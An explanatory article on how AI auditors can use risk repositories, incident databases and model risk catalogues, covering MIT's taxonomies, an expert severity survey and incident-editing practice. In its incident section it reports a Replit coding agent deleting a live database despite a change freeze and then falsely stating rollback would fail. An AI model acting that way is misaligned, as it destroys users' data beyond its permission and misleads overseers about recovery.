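# Risk repositories, incident databases and model-level risk catalogues in the auditing of AI systems

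## Three kinds of record an AI auditor can use

Researchers, journalists and software developers have for years recorded how artificial intelligence (AI) goes wrong and how people misuse it, producing three kinds of public record. A risk repository is a structured collection of risks drawn from published frameworks rather than observed events. The largest is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An incident database is a structured collection of reports of real-world harm or near harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. In a model-level catalogue, each entry is tied to a particular AI model and, where known, a particular dataset. One example is the AI Model Risk Catalog, compiled from documents that developers post alongside their models.

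Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that the three kinds of record complement each other. They say the repository and the database supply depth and examples of broad social harm, while the catalogue links risks to specific models and datasets, giving the detail that systematic auditing needs. They see the three together as a shared knowledge base that many different groups can use.

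### Risk, harm, incident and hazard

Rao and colleagues take their basic terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. A risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm. The size of the risk depends on the probability of the event and the severity of its consequences, as Perset and Aranda explain in the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). In their example, a possible explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if many people live nearby. Harm is a risk that has materialised as damage to people, property, institutions or the environment.

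The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be one of four types: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

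These definitions cover much more than technical failures. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so fraud committed with a video generator that works as intended is still an AI incident. Injury to health includes psychological injury. An incident can also occur before a system is deployed. Perset and Aranda note that a developer may already infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

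The databases' definitions differ from the OECD's, most clearly in how they treat near misses. The OECD classifies an event that could have caused harm but did not as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part, and reserves "issue" for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. To count as near harm under the guide, the system must have helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power would qualify, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually would not.

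The word "alleged" also matters, because the database's editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. Similarly, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the accuracy of the news reports from which the Monitor automatically gathers events.

Definitions also differ on whether an incident must be sudden. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that harms which accumulate slowly, such as a gradual loss of human creativity and critical thinking, are unlikely to appear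 in databases that define an incident as a single event. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so in principle it can cover more of these harms. As of July 2025 the field had no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose own working definition includes near misses. Anyone comparing the totals of two databases therefore has to check first what each database's editors count as an incident.

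### What an audit is

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria that ends in documented findings. The developer's staff, an outside firm under contract or a regulator may carry it out. Staff can usually inspect the training data and the model, but they are judging their employer's product. An outside firm is more independent of the developer but often relies on its client for access. A regulator may be able to compel disclosure, though only within the limits of the law it enforces.

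An outside firm might have to audit a company's service that turns a photograph and a script into a video of a person talking. One criterion might be that the service must not produce videos of real people without their consent. The auditors cannot try every photograph with every script, so they have to choose what to test and justify the choice by explaining who a failure could harm and how. They also want to know what others have already found about the underlying model, to avoid repeating work and to decide what to test most thoroughly.

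The auditors then have to decide how bad a result is, for example whether producing a forbidden video in three attempts out of two hundred is a minor defect or a reason to withdraw the product. The OECD offers a scale of severity, but no threshold that would settle such a case. On its scale, a serious AI incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave damage to rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that its definition may differ between jurisdictions. It is better for the auditors to set their own threshold before they run the tests, because they may be tempted to adjust it afterwards.

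Public records can help with each of these decisions, within limits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the MIT repository, lists auditors among the people its data should help. It describes its datasets as research resources and decision-support tools, and warns against presenting them as safety advice. An auditor can use such a dataset to decide which risks to test for, but still has to run the tests.

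### Realistic faces in the three records

All three records include the risk that AI can generate human faces that viewers take for real. Rao and colleagues use this risk to compare the records, and the comparison gives a fair idea of what an auditor can expect from each.

The entry in the AI Model Risk Catalog is the phrase "outputs realistic faces", attached to a text-to-video model, which produces video from a written description. An auditor learns from it which model is involved and which ability its developer thought worth a warning. This is useful if the company under audit has built its service on the same model. But the auditor cannot learn from the phrase who might be harmed, how the model might be misused, how convincing the faces are, or whether the model can reproduce the face of a particular living person. The phrase may not even describe a risk, since realistic faces are presumably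 what many users of a video model want. Rao and colleagues themselves call the description broad, vague and of no help for reducing the harm.

The MIT repository has a fuller text on the same subject, which Rao and colleagues quote. It reports that generative AI "can produce images of people that look very real", that these invented people could pass for users of Facebook, Twitter or Tinder, and that such synthetic identities are already used for malicious purposes. The text describes a mechanism in which an invented person wins a real person's trust on a social platform. To test a service for this risk, an auditor can ask it for several matching portraits of one fictitious person and see whether it refuses, complies or marks the pictures as artificial. However, the text does not identify a model or give the rate at which the deception succeeds. Because it is about people who do not exist,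 an auditor who worked from it alone could easily forget to test for impersonation of real people.

*Incident 876* in the AI Incident Database concerns deepfake videos (AI-generated imitations of real people) that impersonated the Toronto immigration lawyer Max Chaudhary. Someone sent the videos over WhatsApp to an immigrant in Canada and asked for thousands of dollars for legal services. The editors date the incident to 24 November 2024 and attach a single news report. An auditor can take a realistic scenario from the entry, with a photograph of a professional, a script that greets the target by name and a request for money. The entry also shows that the fraudsters targeted immigrants, and that the timing suited them because Canada was changing its immigration rules. An auditor cannot learn which model made the videos, because the editors could enter only "Deepfake technology" as the AI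 system and "Deepfake technology developers" as its developer.

CTV News' *Deepfake videos appear to target Canadian immigrants for thousands of dollars* (2024) reports that the fraud was discovered when somebody telephoned Chaudhary's office to ask how to send the $7,000 they had been discussing, and realised during the call that the man in the videos was not Chaudhary. It does not report that this caller, or anyone else, paid. Chaudhary feared that there might be dozens of other targets, but he had not counted them. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe the case as the use of deepfakes to scam immigrants out of thousands of dollars, which goes further than the evidence supports, whereas the database's editors put "Allegedly" in their title.

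The one documented target suffered near harm financially, because a telephone call interrupted the fraud. Atherton and McGregor's guide gives a close parallel, in which a bank employee stops a victim of voice cloning from transferring money. Under the OECD's definitions, the attempted fraud alone would be a hazard, but the impersonation of Chaudhary could make the whole affair an incident, because the OECD counts reputational harm to individuals as a violation of rights. An auditor could cite the case as proof that criminals use such videos against immigrants, but not as proof of a financial loss.

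The incident number also needs checking. Rao and colleagues give the number 876 both to the Canadian fraud and to a deepfake showing United States congressman Rob Wittman endorsing military support for Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party. In the AI Incident Database, the fraud is 876, but the Wittman video is *Incident 879*. The two pages also carry labels assigned by software, and a reader who only counts labels will miss that they are inconsistent. The main cause is given as "AI" for the fraud and "Human" for the Wittman video, although people used the technology to deceive in both cases.

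### The model, the system and their documentation

The records don't match partly because they describe different objects. The catalogue's entry describes a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a sentence into a video clip. The incident involves a system, the larger arrangement in which somebody used a model. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Atherton and McGregor use a broader definition that includes interfaces, data, human operators and workflows. In one of their examples, a chatbot has the authority to change account credentials, and the harm depends as much on that authority as on the chatbot.

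In the Toronto case, the model contributed a moving face. The fraud also required a messaging service, the names of the target and the person he was engaged to, and a plausible story about legal fees, none of which a test of the model alone would cover. Such a test could show whether the model will imitate a given person from a photograph, but only a test of the finished service could show whether the company asks for proof of consent or blocks an account after a complaint. Two services built on the same model may have quite different safeguards, so an audit finding has to identify both the model version and the product. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It sorts information about incidents into eight dimensions, including separate ones for the AI model, the data, the task and the economic setting.

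For facts about a model, an auditor will usually start with its model card, which the developer publishes to describe the model's uses, limits, data and test results. The phrase about realistic faces comes from such a card. Cards vary greatly because Hugging Face, the website where many developers share their models, does not standardise their content. When Rao and colleagues collected the site's cards in July 2024, only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. A high test score is not a sign of careful documentation either. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that developers who evaluated their models were much more likely to document risks too. However, 789 high performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard, a public ranking by test score, were less accountable.

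Even a complete model card may not serve every reader. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg treat model cards as technical disclosures and propose a separate standard for disclosing risks before deployment. They argue that the people who rely on such disclosures must be able to understand the system's risks. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but the difficulty they describe is real.

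Dataset documentation, often in the form of a data sheet, is the counterpart of a model card for training data. It records where the data came from, what they contain and how they were collected. The Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region (2025), an industry body, treats model cards and data sheets together as the basis for a risk assessment. For a video model that outputs realistic faces, a good data sheet would let an auditor see whether the training data included identifiable people and whether those people had agreed to be included.

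## Risk repositories built from published lists of risks

A risk repository covers AI in general, whereas model cards and data sheets each describe one model or dataset. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the MIT repository in enough detail for readers to check many of their decisions, including a few they had to reverse.

### How the MIT team gathered its material

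In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They used a search that required a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". This search, together with references, citations and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 unique records.

Two authors screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from a reviewer's first decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread once they had stopped finding relevant ones. This saves a lot of reading but relies on the ranking, which failed once. The reviewers were not supposed to stop until they had found four key papers, and one of the four was several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different ranking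 model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following up references and citations, and nine from expert suggestions. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across several sectors and locations. The team left out lists for a single industry, studies of a single kind of risk and anything not in English.

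Five authors then copied the risks from each document into a spreadsheet with page numbers, keeping the original wording where possible. They entered categories and subcategories separately, so the repository's total counts "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" as two risks.

### The causal taxonomy

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing classification, try to place their material in it, study whatever doesn't fit, and revise the classification until it does. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting classification shapes how coders interpret everything else. The team went through the process twice because some documents explained how risks arise, others described the damage, and no single scheme suited both.

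The coders based their classification of causes on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguished eight pathways by which an AI system might become dangerous. Each pathway combined a time (before or after deployment) with a cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or independently). They found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". They later changed "actor" to "entity" after an expert pointed out that a gun used to kill someone is not an actor.

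In the finished causal taxonomy, a coder chooses one value under each of three headings:

- **Entity:** a decision or action by a human causes the risk, or one by an AI system does. "Other" covers interactions between the two and unclear cases.
- **Intent:** the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). "Other" means that the source does not make this clear.
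- **Timing:** the risk occurs before deployment or after it, where deployment means use by people other than the developers. "Other" covers risks that span both phases and those with no stated time.

For example, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, one of the repository's sources, has an entry called "Evasion attack", which covers attempts to make a model give wrong results by slightly altering its input. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the company's software for comparing risk lists, links this entry to categories in both MIT taxonomies. In the causal taxonomy, the entity is "human" because somebody alters the input, the intent is "intentional" because the attacker wants the wrong result, and the timing is "post-deployment". In the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, the entry belongs to subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

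Other entries are harder to classify. IBM's guide links "Impact on the environment" to the post-deployment category, although IBM's description of the risk mentions both training and operation. Under the MIT rule, a risk that spans both phases should go under "other", and Slattery and colleagues illustrate that rule with the energy demand of generative models. They also say that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably. Until someone does, an auditor should use the codes to find entries and read each entry before relying on its code.

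### The DeepMind taxonomy and the seven domains

The domain taxonomy grew out of *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They had sorted 20 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
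- environmental and socioeconomic harms

They marked ten of the 20 risks as observed and the other ten, including fraud, as anticipated. The MIT taxonomy does not make this distinction, so an auditor cannot tell from a subdomain whether anyone has recorded that kind of harm.

Slattery and colleagues chose this taxonomy because it was comprehensive, widely cited and already revised over several publications. One team member tried it on 100 entries. Those that did not fit mostly concerned technical failures, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance in the development of AI. The team therefore added a seventh domain for the safety and failures of AI systems, and new subdomains elsewhere. After another 100 entries, the team reworded several labels to suit systems other than language models. After the remaining 577, it split one subdomain to separate AI systems that pursue their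 own goals from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which people could also misuse.

That made 23 subdomains, the number the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) still gave that December. The team later added a 24th for risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Such systems may fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, come into conflict, or collude against their users' interests. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although both were meant to clear a path. Testing either model alone might well have missed the problem.

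The table lists the current domains, with the share of all entries in each and the share of source documents that mention it, as reported by Slattery and colleagues.

| Domain | Subdomains | Entries | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
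| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 52% |
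| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

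Citing a subdomain by name as well as number avoids confusion, because the paper and the repository's web page number them differently. Cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 on the web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.2 is fraud. The numbering also matters beyond the repository, because the initiative sorts reported incidents by risk domain in its AI Incident Tracker and connects its datasets in the AI Risk Navigator.

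### Four versions in sixteen months

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the second version added 13 documents and about 300 risks in December 2024. The third, in April 2025, added nine documents and about 600 risks, and the fourth, in December 2025, added nine documents and about 200 risks. Version 4 is the newest update that the initiative lists among its resources. The accompanying paper, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, gives a total of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The original 777 risks plus the rounded additions come to more than that, so the paper's total is the better one to cite.

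The total number of entries grew by more than half in April 2025 because the nine new documents contributed about 67 entries each, compared with an average of 18 for the original 43. If an auditor plotted the totals over time, the steep rise would mostly reflect longer source lists rather than an increase in AI risk.

Two of the documents added to the repository in December 2025 are based on incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues derived their taxonomy from 499 reported incidents. The document by Stanley and Lettie, of the American research organisation MITRE, is based on 135 incidents involving chatbots. Some risks in the repository are therefore generalisations from recorded events, so an auditor who finds the same risk in the repository and in an incident database may not have two independent pieces of evidence for it.

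### Two other designs: IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024

IBM publishes the AI Risk Atlas as part of the documentation for watsonx, its AI platform. The atlas has a regular format, whereas the MIT team preserves many authors' wording. Each entry briefly describes the risk, explains why it is a concern and names the group it belongs to. Labels show whether the risk is specific to generative AI or amplified by it, and what type of risk it is. "Evasion attack" has the type "inference", the stage at which a trained model processes an input, while "Toxic output" has the type "output". The type helps an auditor decide whether to test for a risk by altering the model's inputs, as with evasion attacks, or by examining its outputs, as with toxic output.

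*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) draws the categories of its taxonomy, AIR 2024, from government regulations and company policies. This is convenient for auditors, whose criteria often come from the same kinds of document. But a danger may be serious long before legislators or companies write it into a rule, and until then it is unlikely to appear in the taxonomy.

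Slattery and colleagues at MIT coded both lists against their 24 subdomains and found entries for 16 in IBM's atlas and 11 in AIR 2024. They found entries on cyberattacks and weapons only in AIR 2024, and entries on false information, unreliable performance and opaque decisions only in IBM's atlas. An auditor who used both lists would still have no entries for six subdomains, including dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

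A source may cover a risk even if the matching subdomain is empty, because the coders put each entry in only one subdomain. IBM's atlas, for instance, has an entry called "dangerous use", which they may have put in a different one.

These two lists are broader than most. The median document covers eight subdomains, and none covers all 24. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), covers 20 but not unequal performance across groups. Auditors who used only that list to examine the video service described earlier might never check whether the service produces worse results for people with darker skin. Finding such gaps is the best use of the repository, and Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. The checklist also has gaps, because it cannot include dangers that nobody has yet published.

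### What the number of entries measures

The most frequent risks are not necessarily the most important, because the number of entries depends on how finely authors divide a subject. A few authors who split a subject into many headings can give it as many entries as one that far more authors have raised. For example, multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each make up 3% of the entries, but only 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks, while 37% mention false or misleading information.

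Repetition also distorts the count. The sources include three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the MIT team describes some of the risks in them as near-identical. They also include two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Risks repeat because the team chose to record what each document contains, which lets a user trace every entry to its source. The share of documents that mention a concern is a somewhat better guide to how widespread it is, but successive publications by the same team inflate that figure as well.

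Neither figure measures likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture these or how risks interact. They found that 62% of the coded risks occur after deployment and 13% before it. They do not claim that this balance is right, and they warn that it may hide threats from the development process. They say that judging whether it is wrong would require evidence of how frequent and severe the risks are.

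### Other criticisms and the makers' replies

The domains overlap, so AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. Slattery and colleagues accept this and have their coders assign each entry to the single most relevant subdomain. This keeps entries from counting twice in the percentages, but a user who searches only one subdomain will miss relevant entries in related ones. An auditor interested in fake videos would need to search at least fraud, disinformation and privacy.

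The causal taxonomy has a similar difficulty, since many harms result from both human decisions and the behaviour of an AI system. Its makers concede that the choice between "human" and "AI" simplifies this. About a fifth of the coded entries are under "other", which covers both interactions between humans and AI and sources that give no clear cause, so readers cannot tell from the label which applies.

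The entries also vary in detail. The coders could place only 1,480 of the 1,725 in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. Some of the rest were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Others did not describe a risk, such as the heading "Governance - Regulation". The problem comes partly from the source documents, since only 12 of the 74 define risk explicitly and 32 do not describe their method in detail. Slattery and colleagues say they recorded risks as the sources presented them to avoid imposing their own interpretation. This is reasonable for a reference work, but it means that users must interpret the entries themselves.

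Source selection is a more serious problem, because users cannot see what is missing. Twenty-two documents have a corresponding author in the United States, 14 in the United Kingdom and 11 in China. DeepMind, whose taxonomy shaped the domains, is the most common affiliation, with six documents. The makers say they lacked the resources to find and translate work in languages other than English. They also suggest that people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a specialised taxonomy. Since the original search, they have added 31 of the 122 documents recommended by experts and the public. Recommendations can keep a collection current with little effort, but they favour work that the repository's audience already knows.

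A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with colleagues when necessary. The makers agree that having two people extract and code everything independently would reduce bias and error.

### What experts think matters most

The MIT initiative has since tried to add the missing assessment of how severe the risks are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who assessed the 24 subdomains. The panel included corporate risk managers, professors and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

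The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. They ran three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm over the next five years at each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

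They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices. In the other, they make what MIT Sloan, the university's business school, calls cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the highest mean severity, both 3.49 out of 5. The mean estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%). With mitigation, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

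The next table sets the experts' five most severe risks beside three that are prominent in the repository.

| Subdomain | Entries | Documents | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 4% | 41% | Yes |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | Yes |
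| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | No |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | No |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% | No |

The number of entries on a risk is a poor predictor of how severe experts think it is. The clearest mismatch is competitive dynamics, which accounts for about 1% of the entries but ties for first in severity. Unfair discrimination appears in more documents than any other subdomain but is not in the experts' top five. Cyberattacks and weapons, however, rank high on both severity and the share of documents.

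The survey is not a fully independent check on the repository. Many of the experts also co-authored the study, and its authors include Gipiškis, Sherman and Eisenberg, whose own lists are among the repository's sources. If anything, this makes the mismatch more informative, because people who help write such lists would have the least reason to disagree with them.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They also concede that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. An expert thinking of financial loss may have chosen "catastrophic" much more readily than one thinking of deaths. The categories overlap here too, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities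 and weapons. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so several experts said their ratings for AI welfare reflected uncertainty about the question.

The experts also considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. These answers could help a regulator decide which industries to audit first.

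The experts' ratings are less useful for planning a particular audit, because the experts rated harm to the world, not the failings of one product. Competitive dynamics may be among the most serious risks on the list, but no test of a video service would detect them. Fraud was not in the experts' top five, but it may well be the first thing to test for in that service.

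## Incident databases and how reported harms are classified

The editors of an incident database work from reports of past events, whereas the experts in the MIT survey estimated what might happen. The editors have to decide which reports qualify, which ones describe the same event, and what kind of harm each event caused.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by writing and running code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. Its output then stated that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called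 the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

### From news story to Incident 1152

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. The submitter enters the source's web address, title, author, date and full text, and leaves the incident number blank if the event seems to be new. An editor then searches the existing records for the same event under other names.

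Before opening a new incident, the editor asks five questions from the October 2026 version of Atherton and McGregor's guide. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help to cause the event? Was there harm or credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate? For the third, the editor considers whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The Replit case passes all five. If the agent had deleted a practice database that nobody relied on, the case would probably have failed the fourth, because the guide normally excludes errors that stay inside testing.

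The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, while an incident is an editor's summary of an event and can include any number of reports. *Incident 1152*, for example, groups five news stories about the Replit agent, from outlets including The Register and Tom's Hardware. Editors also file later lawsuits, apologies and official inquiries under the original incident. The editor writes a neutral description of about 500 characters and dates the incident by when the event happened, using a publication date only as a last resort.

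An event may become a "variant" of the first incident if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harms. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files. The editors gave that case its own number, 1178, and linked the two as similar incidents, which fits the rule because the systems are different. Variants exist because popular systems repeat their errors. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that even a small chance of a false answer from a widely used chatbot can affect thousands of people.

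Some events have no clear boundaries. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The editors recorded one incident, though they could have recorded a separate one for each family. For a disinformation campaign, editors following the current guide can record both the campaign and a notable episode within it, sometimes from the same report. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on editorial convention.

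The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Daniel Atherton, one of the two incident editors it names, with contributing 902 new incidents. The next named contributor has 93. Relying so heavily on one person probably makes the records more consistent, but it also means that one editor's habits affect more than half of the collection. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) propose software that would rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report and let the editor choose among them. They found that comparing full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points.

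Older records don't always follow the current rules. Incident 1152 lists "vibe coding platform" and "Replit AI agent" among the developers and deployers, although the guide now puts products in a separate field for the systems involved. An auditor who counts incidents by developer should check for such entries first.

### Optional taxonomies of harm and cause

The basic record in the AI Incident Database describes the harm in words but does not classify it. Outside contributors have supplied taxonomies for that purpose and, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*, are responsible for them.

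The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The taxonomy also separates actual harm from near misses and from harm that might occur later. Two annotators classify each incident independently, a colleague reviews their work, and some incidents go through a further random check, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators' cultural and personal backgrounds differ.

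The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The annotator also records the supporting passage from the report and explains the choice. For the Replit agent, the goal of writing software would be marked "known", but any technical explanation of why the freeze did not stop the agent would probably be marked "potential", because outsiders cannot inspect the system. GMF is a poor fit for incidents like the Toronto deepfake fraud, where the technology may have worked as intended.

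Neither taxonomy covers the whole database. In 2024 the database contained more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Incident 1152 has neither label, so an auditor who searched by CSET harm type would miss it.

Incident 1152 has labels from the MIT taxonomies, marked "Machine-Classified". They put the deletion under "lack of capability or robustness" and describe it as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. These labels seem reasonable for the deletion, but the record has room for only one subdomain, so they do not cover the fabricated data or the false statement about recovery.

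### Automatic collection at the OECD and manual curation at AIAAIC

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software for the decisions that Atherton and McGregor make by hand. It starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening. As the OECD explains, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then process the groups that mention AI:

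1. A small model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label decides. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
3. Another model writes the title, summary and harm types from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets.
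4. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The Monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a court ruled on the Replit case a year later, an editor at the AI Incident Database would add a report of the ruling to Incident 1152, but the Monitor might well create a new entry.

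Nobody has to read an entry before it appears, so errors can get through. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data, possibly because the model writes its summary when the event enters the Monitor, before later reporting can correct it. The event may still count as an incident because it disrupted a business, but an auditor who copied the explanation into a report would overstate the harm.

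AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Like the AI Incident Database, it is curated by people, but its scope is broader. It covers simpler algorithms and automation as well as AI, and it includes controversies, so a public dispute over a system can qualify even if nobody has documented an injury or a loss. This helps auditors learn what people object to, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of harm.

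### How large the collections are

In September 2026, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was Incident 1697. The database probably contains slightly fewer than 1,697 incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new numbers from May to July. Some new numbers are for older events. Incident 1690, which the editors added in September, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local broadcaster had reported in October 2022.

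The OECD's Monitor held roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards in the same month. Its methodology page gives the average daily intake as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, a difference of about 7,300 entries a year. An undated AIAAIC description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts AIAAIC's own collection at "1,000+" entries.

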